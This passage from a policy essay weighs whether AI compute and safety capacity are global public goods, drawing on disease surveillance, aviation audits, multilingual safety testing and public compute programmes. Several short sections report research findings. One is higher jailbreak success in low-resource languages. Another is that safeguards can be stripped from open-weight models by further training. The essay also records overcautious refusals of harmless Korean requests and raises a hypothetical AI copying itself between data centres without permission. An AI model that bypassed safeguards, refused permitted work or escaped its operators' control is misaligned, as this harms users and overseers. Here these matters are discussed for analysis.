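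The paper also distinguishes a core good from the tools that help provide it, and allows that the tools may be rivalrous or excludable. For development infrastructure, the table lists the core good as "equitable AI development capacity". That capacity consists largely of chips, data and engineers in particular places, so classing chips as tools does not make the capacity a public good. An engineer working for one country, for example, is unavailable to another at the same time. The concessions in the text are a better guide than the table because they name specific resources, while the table condenses several groups' positions into a few words.

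### Inputs to public goods

Supporters of public compute can reply that its value lies in what people make with it. The legal scholar Brett Frischmann developed the general argument. His *An Economic Theory of Infrastructure and Commons Management* (2005) distinguishes commercial, public and social infrastructure by what users produce and how far it benefits other people. His *Infrastructure Commons in Economic Perspective* describes infrastructure as an input to many kinds of production, whose outputs are often public goods.

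On the imaginary cluster, one team's 200 chips for 30 days come to 144,000 chip-hours, or $288,000 at $2 an hour. A bank that expects to earn $400,000 from a chatbot will pay that itself. A safety team expects to gain only $100,000 from developing a new test, but the published test is worth $10,000 to each of 50 countries. The total value is $600,000, more than twice the cost, yet the team will not buy the compute unless someone else contributes.

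This is a good argument for subsidising the safety team, but compute is still not a public good. Lamp oil helps a lighthouse provide a public good, but the oil can be burned only once and the merchant can refuse to sell it. The argument also gives no reason to subsidise the bank. The argument's strength depends on what users do with the machines and whether they share the results.

Frischmann argues more broadly for keeping infrastructure open, partly because markets are not necessarily good at judging how much of it society needs. Users pay for the benefits they expect to receive themselves, and managers may not know in advance which project will help outsiders most. When a cluster has spare capacity, it makes sense to admit almost anyone. If ten teams apply for five places, the managers have to choose, and they could reasonably favour teams that promise to publish.

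### Kaul's argument about publicness

Kaul and colleagues question the inference that a private good should be left to the market. They distinguish a good's potential to be public from whether a society has made it public. A good has a special potential to be public if it is non-rivalrous, non-excludable or both. It is "de facto public" if everyone can actually use it, even if a provider could have kept people out.

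Governments can choose to make a good public. A school can refuse a child, and each class has limited seats, but many governments provide enough places in basic education that children do not have to compete for them. Patents do the opposite by making knowledge exclusive. Kaul and Mendoza, in *What are global public goods?*, write that a good's global reach is also "in most instances a matter of policy choice". Kaul and colleagues find universal access to basic education and health care among the global public goods in a UN plan. A minimum of AI capacity in every country would fit beside them.

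But a cluster that turns away half its applicants is not public by this definition either. It would need 2,000 chips to admit all ten teams, and 20,000 to admit a hundred. A country needs no more school places than it has children, but a team with 200 chips can often use 400.

A fixed ration is more realistic. If a government gave each of ten million students 100 chip-hours a year, it would need a billion chip-hours, or about 114,000 chips running day and night. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost $2 billion a year. A large rich country could make such a ration de facto public, but most poor countries could not without help.

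Kaul's definition also cannot justify providing a good. If compute becomes public only because governments decide to share it, the fact that it is public can't be the reason for that decision, and supporters still need an argument for sharing it. Kaul and colleagues intend the definition to be descriptive, and say that countries should provide more of a global public good only where doing so is cost-effective.

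### Clubs with open membership

A shared cluster looks more like a public good when it has spare capacity. If four teams are using 800 of the 1,000 chips, a fifth can use the other 200 without taking any from them, but a sixth would leave some team without a place. Frischmann calls such resources "partially (non)rival" because their capacity is finite but renewable. Yochai Benkler, also a legal scholar, objects that they are rivalrous and only "nonscarce" over much of their range. The cluster's managers face the same limit under either description.

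Up to that limit, the cluster works as a club good, and its owners could open membership to every country. But open membership does not add chips. If each new member has to pay for another 200, the club can keep growing, though countries that cannot pay remain outside unless existing members buy chips for them, which is aid.

Clubs may also need less outside money than other providers of shared goods. Kaul and colleagues report the economist Todd Sandler's view that clubs tend to provide their goods efficiently. A club can recover its costs from its members instead of relying on an international levy. Countries can therefore share idle machines without treating them as a global public good.

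### The same inputs, a shareable output

Safety research uses the same scarce resources as other AI development. Suppose one of the ten teams wants to find a way to tell when an AI system is hiding its actions. It uses 144,000 chip-hours and several people's time, so another team has to wait, just as it would if those resources went to training a chatbot for farmers. But if the safety team publishes a method that works, ten thousand engineers can use it without repeating the research.

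Useful knowledge is not always published. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons who developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations. A Flemish surgeon publicly demonstrated a similar device in 1723. By contrast, when a Volvo engineer invented the modern three-point seat belt in 1959, the company let other manufacturers use the patent without paying royalties. Both designs were non-rivalrous, but the Chamberlens excluded others from using theirs. Only the design of the seat belt was free, since manufacturers still had to make a belt for every seat.

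Many comparisons between safety research and capacity-building are unfair, because they set the outputs of research against the inputs of capacity-building. Each has both.

| | Safety research | Capacity-building |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalrous inputs | Researchers' time, compute, electricity | Trainers' and officials' time, compute, electricity |
| Outputs that others can copy | Published methods, tests and incident reports | Open datasets, courses, model laws and open-weight models |
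| Outputs that mostly stay local | Safer products for one company's customers | Trained staff and working public services |

Capacity programmes and grants for open safety research buy similar scarce inputs, but they differ in how much of the result others can copy. The research is produced for others to copy, whereas much of what a capacity programme produces is meant to stay with the recipient, as when a ministry trains its own engineers. Donors can increase the shareable part by asking recipients to publish their datasets, course materials and contract templates, but they cannot make the engineers' time shareable in the same way.

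Free access to research also does not guarantee equal benefits. Kaul and colleagues recommend judging a public good separately on who can use it, who takes part in decisions about it, and how its net benefits are distributed. Published safety research does well on access, but engineers may need chips to apply it. Lovén makes a similar point about open-weight models, arguing that without public compute, only those who own the chips can audit them.

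Whether a country needs compute and staff to benefit from published safety research depends on who has to apply it. If a developer uses a published method to make a widely used model safer, people in a country with no chips or engineers can benefit without doing anything. If each country has to test the model in its own languages or adapt the method to its own hospitals, it also needs its own compute and staff or access to someone else's.

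## Whether weak capacity in one country harms others

An inspector's time in Nairobi is a private good, but the inspector's work may still protect people in Lima. If one country's weak institutions endanger every other country, strengthening them provides a global public good, and rich countries have a selfish reason to pay for poor countries' regulators. If the harm stays within the country, the case for helping has to rest on need and fairness.

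*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) argues that helping countries with weak capacity also serves the interests of other countries. It proposes long-term help with training, regulation and standards for the least developed regions, modelled partly on the assistance programmes of the World Health Organization (WHO), and predicts that this would improve "global AI safety resilience". The prediction depends on the weakest-link rule, under which the world is only as safe as its least capable country. That rule applies only if weak capacity in one country can harm others. This could happen if developers move to lax jurisdictions, incidents go unnoticed or unreported, or criminals work from places that cannot police them.

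### How the harm might travel

The idea that developers will move to wherever the rules are loosest is still conjecture, and there is no documented case of a leading developer moving abroad to escape safety rules. GIGA, a research institute in Hamburg, expects permissive countries to attract more AI business, but with more misuse. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) criticises OpenAI's warning that "regulatory arbitrage" will drive development to places with minimal oversight. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) suggests that some developers may choose the more lenient of Europe's national sandboxes, in which companies try out AI systems under a regulator's supervision.

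Leading developers also need chips, power, engineers and access to large markets, so the poorest countries are unlikely to host them. Even a state with plenty of expert staff can choose to regulate lightly, and training more staff would not change that choice.

The evidence on unreported incidents is better, but incomplete. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that three countries accounted for 60 per cent of the incidents in one public database, and that American and European newspapers were the top sources for another. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) compares the route into such a database to a funnel. An incident has to pass several stages, such as someone recognising the harm as an AI failure, and biases at successive stages multiply. If there were four stages, an incident with an 80 per cent chance of passing each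 one would reach the database 41 per cent of the time, while an incident with a 40 per cent chance at each stage would reach it less than 3 per cent of the time.

A lopsided record does not prove that anyone abroad suffers. In the framework's example, a credit-scoring model penalises people in certain postcodes of a non-English-speaking country until someone replaces it, and the victims all live in that country. Harm could cross borders if an update made the hypothetical health ministry's tuberculosis model miss more cases and no clinic noticed, because ministries elsewhere would go on using the same update. Knight, in *The global AI dialogue must build infrastructure, not just consensus*, calls for trusted channels through which governments could learn quickly about safety incidents, but these would help only if someone had detected the incident. Neither incident study traces harm in one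 country to an unreported failure in another.

The documented cases of harm across borders involve crime. Scam syndicates go "jurisdiction shopping" for places with weak governance, according to a UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) report covered by NDTV. When police pressure rose, gangs moved from countries such as Myanmar and Laos to East Timor, Pacific island states and parts of Africa. They have advertised for speakers of German, Polish, Spanish and other European languages as they expand into new markets. UN News reports that the networks use AI for deepfakes and voice cloning, and Fortune (2026) reports that criminals are using AI to steal from victims worldwide.

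Weak law enforcement in one country therefore harms people in others, and AI now contributes to that harm. It is less clear that a lack of AI capacity is to blame. UNODC called corruption the "primary enabler" of this kind of crime. *A World of Deceit* (Amerhauser and Goodwin, 2026) lists political protection among six factors that strengthen scam centres, and describes centres in Europe and Latin America as well as in Africa and South East Asia. Teaching a health ministry to test AI models will not make a police chief who takes bribes raid a scam centre. The evidence on scams supports making police and courts more honest, but gives little reason to subsidise chips.

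Much of the expected harm falls on the countries with weak institutions themselves. Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, argues that a model can pass every safety test abroad and still do damage where courts, regulators and the press cannot respond to its failures. One example is machine translation that rendered "antibiotics" as "insecticides". Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, also expect the effects of advanced AI to fall disproportionately on countries with weak state institutions. Partnership on AI's *Closing the AI Assurance Divide* (2026) adds that methods for assessing whether AI is trustworthy were developed mainly in advanced economies and leave many risks elsewhere unaddressed. These are serious reasons to help, but they concern those countries' own needs rather than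 harm to others.

### Disease surveillance

The best-known weak links are in public health. The International Health Regulations, which WHO's members revised in 2005, bind nearly every country and require each government to maintain the staff, laboratories and reporting systems needed to detect outbreaks. A government has 48 hours to assess an urgent report, and then 24 hours to notify WHO if the event might become an international emergency. Governments that don't comply face no formal penalty. They had until 2012 to build these capacities, but by 2014 only about a third of governments said they had them.

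The West African Ebola epidemic showed how weak capacity in one country can harm others. The virus spread in Guinea for about three months before anyone identified it in March 2014. The epidemic killed more than 11,000 people, nearly all of them in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, and travellers carried the virus as far as the United States. In July, an infected traveller landed in Lagos. Nigeria used trained staff and an emergency centre from its polio campaign to trace hundreds of contacts, and stopped the outbreak at 20 cases. If it had failed, the virus could have spread abroad from Lagos, a city of well over ten million people with flights to much of the world.

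Evidence from Covid-19 fits the theory less well. The 2019 Global Health Security Index rated the United States and Britain the best-prepared countries in the world, but both went on to report higher death rates than many countries with lower scores. A government can have capacity and use it badly, or detect an outbreak and hesitate to report it because other countries may ban travel and trade.

The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank has hosted since 2022, pays for surveillance, laboratories and health workers in poorer countries. Its first round of grants gave $338 million to 37 countries. WHO and the World Bank had estimated that outside funding fell short by about $10 billion a year. The epidemics that the fund's laboratories and trained staff prevent are much harder to count than the laboratories and staff themselves.

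### Aviation audits

Weak aviation oversight in one country can endanger people in others, because airlines fly abroad. In 1990 a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed on Long Island, killing 73 people. Two years later, American regulators began to rate how well foreign governments supervised their airlines. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, made its audits compulsory for members in 1999. ICAO publishes the results of these audits, which examine each country's aviation authority rather than its airlines. The auditors check that the authority has adequate laws and qualified inspectors, licenses operators properly and gets faults fixed.

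The audits matter because other countries act on them. After an audit in 2015, ICAO flagged a significant safety concern in Thailand, and Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. Thailand set up a new aviation authority and re-examined its airlines, and ICAO lifted the warning in 2017. American regulators restored Thailand's top rating only in 2025. So an audit can force a government to repair a weak institution, though this may take years. Fatal accidents have become rarer worldwide since the audits began, but better aircraft and training also contributed, so it is hard to tell how much the audits helped.

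### Does AI have the same weak links?

An outbreak grows by itself and may reach other countries before they notice it. The country where it starts has the first chance to stop it, and perhaps the only chance to do so cheaply. An unsafe aircraft does not multiply, and a bad safety audit has consequences because other countries can refuse to let the aircraft land.

A fault in a widely used AI model is present in every copy from the day of release. Testers in any country might find it, and if the developer runs the model on its own servers, one correction can reach every user. Finding such a fault follows the best-shot rule more closely than the weakest-link rule, because a country that tests nothing does not undo what others find.

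The comparison with disease works better for faults that appear only in one language or setting, which testers elsewhere are likely to miss, and for open-weight models. A developer cannot correct copies of these models that people have already downloaded, so each country needs officials who can order hospitals or banks to stop using them. In both cases, though, most of the victims will usually live in the country with the weak regulator. Blomquist and colleagues are more hopeful about spillovers, and expect that measures against local AI risks will often reduce global ones too.

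An AI system that copied itself from one data centre to another without permission would be much more like a virus. A country that could not monitor its data centres might then endanger everyone, and the weakest-link argument would apply to AI almost unchanged. That danger is still hypothetical. It is a reason for caution and perhaps for some early spending, but it is not yet enough to support the argument by itself.

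### Where the most capable models come from

The main objection to the weakest-link argument is that most countries do not build the systems that could do the most damage. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, compared with 35 in China and 13 in the rest of the world. The United States and China therefore accounted for 88 per cent of the total. They also had 90 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters. Private companies produced 91 per cent of the notable models.

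If a leading developer loses control of a system, better regulators in a hundred other countries may make little difference. The weakest-link rule could still apply, because one careless developer might be enough to cause a catastrophe, but the links would be a handful of companies and the governments that supervise them. Hiring inspectors in a country with no such company would not reduce this risk.

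Some weak institutions are in rich countries. The United Nations panel found that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to understand rapid changes in AI and adapt their rules. An understaffed agency that supervises a leading developer may endanger more foreigners than one anywhere else. This is a reason to fund institutional capacity, but in countries that few people think of as needing aid.

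The objection is weaker once a model is available for download, because people in any country can then run it or change it. The panel warns of a gap in safety and security between open and closed models that will matter more as open ones reach dangerous capabilities. A few governments can supervise the companies that train the strongest models, but not everyone who runs a downloaded one, so many more countries matter for misuse of downloaded models.

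### Three ways to spend the same money

In a made-up example, a poorly staffed regulator contributes 2 units of safety, a better-equipped regulator contributes 3, and the safety team at the strongest laboratory contributes 7. A donor can pay for 3 more units, but how much they improve overall safety depends on the aggregation rule, which is how the separate contributions combine.

| Use of the money | Resulting contributions | Sum | Minimum (weakest link) | Maximum (best shot) |
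|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet spent | 2, 3, 7 | 12 | 2 | 7 |
| All to the weakest regulator | 5, 3, 7 | 15 | 3 | 7 |
| All to the strongest laboratory | 2, 3, 10 | 15 | 2 | 10 |
| Spread evenly | 3, 4, 8 | 15 | 3 | 8 |
| Two units to the weakest regulator, one to the other | 4, 4, 7 | 15 | 4 | 7 |

Even under the weakest-link rule, raising both regulators to 4 is better than giving everything to the weaker one, because after the first unit the other regulator becomes the weak link.

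A donor may not know which rule applies. Suppose the weakest-link rule applies with probability *p* and the best-shot rule applies otherwise. Raising both regulators to 4 adds 2 units under the weakest-link rule and none under the best-shot rule, so its expected gain is 2*p*. Funding the laboratory has an expected gain of 3(1 − *p*). Both gains equal 1.2 when *p* = 0.6, and at any other *p* one of them is larger than 1.2. An even split adds 1 unit under either rule, so it is never the best choice in this example.

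Real prices would change the result. If one laboratory engineer's salary would pay five inspectors in a poorer country, the same money might buy 3 units at the laboratory and 6 at the weakest regulator. The sum rule would then favour funding the regulator.

The strict weakest-link rule also overstates how much most real dangers depend on the weakest country. Under it, improving a hundred regulators achieves nothing if one government refuses help and stays at 2. With outbreaks, reducing the risk in one country helps even if another doesn't improve. Suppose two countries each have a 10 per cent chance this year of letting a dangerous outbreak escape. The chance that neither does is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent. Cutting one country's risk to 2 per cent raises that chance to 0.98 × 0.9 = 88 per cent.

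No single rule fits AI as a whole. Research on new safety methods follows the best-shot rule. Testing in many languages is closer to a sum, because each language tested adds coverage. The self-interested case for funding poor countries' regulators is strongest where attackers elsewhere can exploit a fault in one place, and the best evidence of this concerns language.

### Safeguards in less common languages

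Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but much of this training is in English. A malicious user needs only one language in which the safeguards fail, so even people who never speak that language have a reason to care how well the safeguards work in it.

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of the research, cites a finding that attempts to bypass the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-4 succeeded 79 per cent of the time in low-resource languages, which have little digital text to train on. The success rate was under 15 per cent in widely used languages. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and later tests have found smaller gaps between languages.

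In their 2025 joint exercise on language, national institutes had human reviewers judge the answers of two open-weight models in ten languages. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, report that safeguards in other languages were usually slightly weaker than in English, but stayed within about 10 to 15 per cent of it. Privacy safeguards were weaker in English than in several other languages. In some cases the choice of model mattered more than the language. In Kiswahili, for example, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points. These results come from only one run per language, and most languages had few reviewers, so small differences mean little.

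Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) found in *ROK-FORTRESS* that the gap can reverse. They gave 14 models 1,235 dangerous tasks in English and Korean. When the requests used elaborate tricks, most models gave less harmful answers in Korean. When the requests were plain, the closed models complied 4.5 percentage points less often in Korean on average, while the five international open models complied 6 points more often. Some models were also overcautious in Korean, refusing up to about twice as many harmless requests as in English.

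Korean has far more digital text than Kiswahili or Telugu, so this does not prove that the problem is over. In November 2026 the UN scientific panel still found that people can bypass protections more easily in some low-resource languages, according to UNIN. The evidence suggests that the gap has narrowed in some leading models but persists in some open models and in some languages that few developers test.

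Local testers can find what others miss. In the exercise that Vij and colleagues describe, a second AI model that graded the answers disagreed with human reviewers on 15 per cent of Telugu answers and 18.9 per cent of Japanese ones. A common error, which only a reader of the language could catch, was to pass an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful information anyway. Local knowledge of law matters too. Canada's team translated questions into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers by Canadian rules, and some of the questions no longer tested anything illegal.

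For the later exercise on AI agents, Kenya's institute built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, which a translator could not have done. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no record that Kenya ran any models itself. The leading institutes ran Kenya's tasks and supplied the scoring tools, which were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The people best placed to notice the scoring errors had the least control over the tools. Canada has no documented model runs either, so national income does not fully explain how the work was divided.

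Running some tests locally can be inexpensive. Adan and colleagues also studied twelve African evaluation projects, and report that Sunbird AI in Uganda used about 20 chip-hours for a study of speech recognition, which would cost $40 at $2 an hour. Safety tests of large models would cost more, but steady pay for people who can design a test and repeat it when a new model appears is scarcer than chip time. All twelve projects ran on temporary funding. Orembo proposes a regional safety institute under the African Union, because 54 separate institutes would be hard to staff.

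If such an institute found a flaw while testing an AI model in Kiswahili, fixing it could help protect people in every country. Local evaluation can therefore contribute to a global public good, but only if the developer acts on the findings.

### Access for malicious users

Wider access to compute could also help people who intend harm. *Will AI resilience protect developing nations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, supports sharing AI's benefits with poorer countries but warns that a company might release a model that insurgents in a conflict region could use to cause a catastrophe. Access to computing time adds to this risk if it lets people adapt a model for harm. The United Nations panel notes that users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model by training it further, and that its producer cannot monitor them or intervene.

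A criminal with money can already rent chips, and small models run on an ordinary computer, so the risk a public cluster adds comes from users who could not otherwise afford a large job or whom a commercial provider would have turned away. That risk should be small for a cluster that offers modest allocations to known universities, and larger for one that gives thousands of chips to anyone who asks.

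The usual answer is to screen applicants and attach conditions to their access to compute. Managers would check who applicants are and what they plan to do, keep records of large jobs, and suspend users who break the rules. Nuclear technology offers a precedent. Brookings' *AI safety and security can enable innovation in global majority countries* describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency builds safety standards into its help with that technology. The comparison is limited because inspectors can count nuclear material, whereas a user can copy a finished model and take it away. Conditions on compute therefore work best while the job is still running on the cluster.

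Screening will also turn away honest people. Suppose 10,000 people apply, of whom 10 are malicious, and the managers catch 8 of those 10 but wrongly reject 5 per cent of everyone else. They reject about 508 people, 500 of them honest, and still admit 2 malicious users. Applicants from new universities with no track record are the most likely to be rejected, though the programme exists to help them. Managers could give applicants they are unsure about a small allocation at first and increase it as those users complete their work. This would delay honest users somewhat but limit what malicious users could do.

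Donors would create a weak link if they funded a computing cluster whose managers could not tell whether a user was training a language model for farmers or trying to remove another model's safeguards. A donor that pays for chips in a country with few trained officials should therefore also pay for people to oversee their use.

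## What publicly funded computing and training have achieved

A donor that buys chips and pays people to oversee them achieves little if users could have rented the same chips elsewhere. The case for public provision therefore depends partly on what markets and national governments do not already provide. Computing power is highly concentrated, but AI is getting cheaper so quickly that the location of data centres is a poor guide to what people lack.

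### Where the computing power is

Only 32 countries host data centres that specialise in AI, and Africa and Latin America together have about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* (2026). About a quarter of the world's people live in those two regions, so their capacity per person is roughly a ninth of the world average.

The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded* reports that the figure of 32 countries comes from a census by three University of Oxford researchers. South Africa is the only African country among the 32. iAfrica reports that it has four such sites, two equipped to train models and two to run them, and that American companies own three and a Chinese company owns one.

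The census found 26 sites in the United States and 22 in China, but a count of sites gives a small data centre the same weight as a giant one. The two countries differ much more in capacity. The United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known clusters and China has 15 per cent, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

*AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (Xie, Bistline and colleagues, 2026) provides a newer estimate, based on electrical capacity. The United States had an estimated 67 per cent of the world's AI data centre capacity in 2024, or 9.2 of 13.8 gigawatts. If companies build everything they have announced, at the pace the researchers expect, the American share will rise to 73 per cent by 2030, and the ten largest national markets will together have 93 per cent.

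### What the counts miss

The Oxford team worked from the customer websites of nine cloud companies, which rent out computing time over the internet. This method leaves out government supercomputers, clusters that companies keep for themselves, and small providers such as a local firm renting out a few hundred chips. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* quotes the researchers' warning that their results partly reflect their focus on a small number of large providers.

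The OECD, which developed its method with Oxford researchers, now collects similar data automatically. It rates each cloud zone (a location where customers can rent machines) by the best chip it offers. A zone with one suitable chip gets the same top rating as a zone with 100,000, and the OECD acknowledges that providers do not disclose how many chips they have.

Xie and colleagues listed 9,946 data centres but found direct evidence of AI use at only 181 of the candidates they examined. They then used a statistical model to look for other sites with similar features, such as liquid cooling and densely packed equipment. Where public evidence was missing, they left a site unresolved instead of assuming that it was not used for AI. Countries whose operators publish little will still appear to have less AI capacity than they do, which may be one reason why China has only 5 per cent of the projected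 capacity for 2030.

The research group Epoch AI tracks more than 60 very large AI data centres, some still under construction. Their capacity equals about 27 per cent of the AI computing power now deployed worldwide, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026).

The most important omission is computing rented from abroad. Google offers none of its own AI chips in Africa, and many African firms send their largest computing jobs to Europe, the United States or Asia. Newzroom dot Africa's *Fastest cloud AI chips and zones are outside Africa* (2026) lists the drawbacks as delay, fees for moving data and extra work to comply with the law.

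For many jobs the delay is trivial. Light in a fibre-optic cable travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, and Nairobi is about 6,300 kilometres from Frankfurt, so a signal needs at least

2 × 6,300 ÷ 200,000 = 0.063 seconds

for the return trip. A radiographer waiting for a reading of a chest X-ray would not notice, and an engineer training a model overnight would not care. It matters more for live speech, where several such delays can add up within one exchange. A law that forbids hospitals to send patients' images abroad could stop the project altogether.

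Building computing capacity at home would not necessarily make computing cheaper. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026) models the trade in computing services among 85 countries and finds that production costs differ by only 12 to 20 per cent, because chips make up most of the cost and sell at world prices. Cheap electricity saves little by comparison. As a rough calculation, if a chip and its cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts and the chip rents for an assumed $2 an hour, power that is 5 cents cheaper per kilowatt-hour saves 7 cents an hour.

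Lokshin concludes that the main obstacle for countries hoping to export computing is a lack of credible institutions, including enforceable rules on data, stable regulation and power contracts that buyers can trust. A donated cluster does not provide these. The finding concerns exports, so a country might still want its own machines for sensitive data or as insurance against losing access to foreign ones.

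### Cheaper AI and free models

People who want to use AI rather than own the machines have benefited from a steep fall in prices. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or roughly 13-fold a year. In January 2025, it cost about 30 cents per question for a model to score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, another model did as well for 0.04 cents per question.

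Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, and two years later the decline has slowed to 4.7-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from about threefold a year on one mathematics test to 1,000-fold a year at some levels of performance. Some of the decline may come from companies selling below cost to win customers, and that part could reverse. Even if prices fell only threefold a year, a $9,000 bill would drop to $1,000 in two years.

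Many capable models are also free to download. Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have released some of the strongest. In 2025, Singapore's national programme based a new version of its SEA-LION model on Alibaba's Qwen. A publicly funded team can therefore spend its budget on languages such as Burmese or Tamil instead of repeating the basic training. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models.

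Suppose a ministry of health needs 50 chip-hours to adapt its tuberculosis model. At $2 an hour, the computing costs $100, far less than a radiologist would charge to check several thousand X-rays. A subsidy for chips would therefore save the ministry very little.

The United Nations panel notes that users of an open-weight model can keep sensitive data in their own country and that the developer cannot revoke their access. But the developer may keep the training data and methods secret, so if Alibaba stopped releasing new versions, Singapore's team would have only the old ones to work from.

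The market meets other needs less well. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given AI score has fallen six times faster than the price of computing, so cheaper answers do not make it cheap to train a large model from scratch. Evaluators also gain less than ordinary users, because a regulator who wants to know what the newest model can do has to test that model, not last year's cheaper equivalent. Reasoning models also often do better when more money is spent on running them, according to *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, so a cheap test may miss a dangerous ability.

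Falling prices do not help people who cannot connect, either. Almost 600 million Africans have no electricity, according to *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026). Engineering News' *AI could lift Sub-Saharan Africa economy 4% if power, internet improve* (2026) reports that International Monetary Fund researchers estimated AI could add about 4 per cent to the region's economy over ten years if power, internet access and digital skills improve. Without those improvements, they estimated, the gain could be negligible.

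The remaining gap in computing is therefore narrower than it appears from a map of data centres. Poor users of existing models mainly need electricity, internet access, local data and skills. But researchers who want to train or test large models lack computing time in rich and poor countries, and most public programmes serve these researchers.

### Four programmes

*Mapping global approaches to public compute* (Davies and Vipra, 2024) found that governments provide compute in different ways. Some build supercomputers, while others subsidise time on commercial machines. Programmes in the United States, Europe and India illustrate these choices, and a Swiss-led network tries to work across borders.

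The US National Science Foundation opened a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024. A federal task force had proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years, but the pilot has relied largely on computing time and other resources that agencies and companies contribute. Researchers submit proposals, which reviewers judge on merit.

EuroHPC gets half its money from the EU budget and half from the states that share its supercomputers. Its newer AI Factories combine machines with training and technical help, and it had chosen 19 of them by October 2025. A start-up with little experience can apply for up to 5,000 chip-hours, worth $10,000 at $2 an hour. Larger awards require a more detailed application.

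India relies more on private suppliers. Companies provide the chips, and the government subsidises approved users and sets the terms of access. Davies and Vipra put the subsidies at about $600 million. Brookings describes a pool of about 18,000 chips, though by late 2025 the Indian government was reporting more than 38,000.

Switzerland's foreign ministry, ETH Zurich and EPFL launched the International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN) at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024. Their founding partners include a Finnish supercomputing centre and the training organisation Data Science Africa. ICAIN matches researchers who have little access to computing with computing time and expertise at existing centres, and does not build machines itself.

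| Programme | Source of the computing | Who can use it | What published figures count |
|---|---|---|---|
| US pilot | Agencies' supercomputers and company contributions | US researchers and teachers | More than 400 research teams supported by September 2025 |
| EuroHPC AI Factories | Publicly owned supercomputers | Researchers, companies and public bodies in participating states | Sites chosen and chip-hours awarded |
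| India's subsidised pool | Private suppliers | Indian start-ups, researchers, universities and public bodies | Chips available and projects approved |
| ICAIN | Time on partners' machines | Teams in pilot projects, with a focus on poorer countries | Partners and pilot projects |

The national pools are small compared with the private sector's capacity. The sites that Epoch AI tracks have the capacity of about 12 million Nvidia H100 chips, which is more than 300 times the number of chips in India's pool. If all 38,000 Indian chips ran constantly, they would supply about 333 million chip-hours a year, or 14 minutes for each person in India. That is enough for thousands of research projects, but far too little for a universal service.

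Three of the four programmes also limit access to their own country or region. An engineer in Nairobi cannot apply for India's subsidy, and EuroHPC serves organisations in participating states. Only ICAIN is designed mainly to help people elsewhere. A regional centre can serve people in other countries too. According to Brookings, South Africa's Centre for High Performance Computing gives researchers from across southern Africa time on publicly owned machines.

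### Activity and results

The figures in the table show what programmes have handed out, but not whether this helped teams achieve anything they otherwise could not have. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025) has a wider scope, but it draws on documents, two round tables and interviews with more than 20 policymakers and experts, so it is more useful for understanding how programmes work than what difference they make.

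The European Court of Auditors found the same weakness in Europe. When it examined the EU's AI spending in 2024, it criticised the European Commission for doing too little to track what the money achieved. The audit shows that a large budget can run for years without anyone knowing the results. It took place before EuroHPC had chosen its first AI Factory, so it does not show that the factories have failed.

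Programmes with more applicants than places could learn much more at little cost. Suppose that a programme gives $50,000 of computing time to each of 100 teams and narrowly rejects another 100. Two years later, 60 of the successful teams have released a useful tool, but so have 50 of the rejected ones, which rented chips or used a smaller model. The programme would probably report 60 successes at about $83,000 each. The computing made the difference in only about ten cases, at a cost of

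$5,000,000 ÷ 10 = $500,000 each.

That might still be good value if one of the ten tools were a safety test that developers everywhere adopted, but judging this requires a comparison with what users would have managed without public compute. The table includes no such comparison, so its counts cannot support a claim that public compute has led to more research, more companies or better public services.

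Davies and Vipra's interviews give some reason to think that small awards are worthwhile. Interviewees said that most researchers and start-ups need a small cluster for development work, along with software, support and training, and that even modest access can transform what a small company can do. Governments often prefer larger projects. Britain cancelled a supercomputer in 2024 that would have cost around £900 million, then announced a replacement for up to £750 million the following year, and researchers cannot plan around a machine whose funding depends on the next budget.

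### Who gets the time

Reviewing proposals for scientific merit can favour institutions that already have a lead. A team with its own chips can run a small experiment first and show the reviewers that its idea works, which a team without chips cannot do. If reviewers also count past publications, each award makes the next one easier to win.

Davies and Vipra's interviewees reported that India had difficulty setting fair criteria and distributing resources evenly. One of the largest awards went to Sarvam AI, a start-up that had already raised tens of millions of dollars. It received the use of 4,096 H100 chips, more than a tenth of the programme's 38,000, to build an Indian language model. This can reasonably be defended, because training a large model takes many chips at once, and dividing them equally among hundreds of applicants would have left nobody able to do it. Still, a programme that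 advertises wide access can end up giving much of its capacity to a few recipients.

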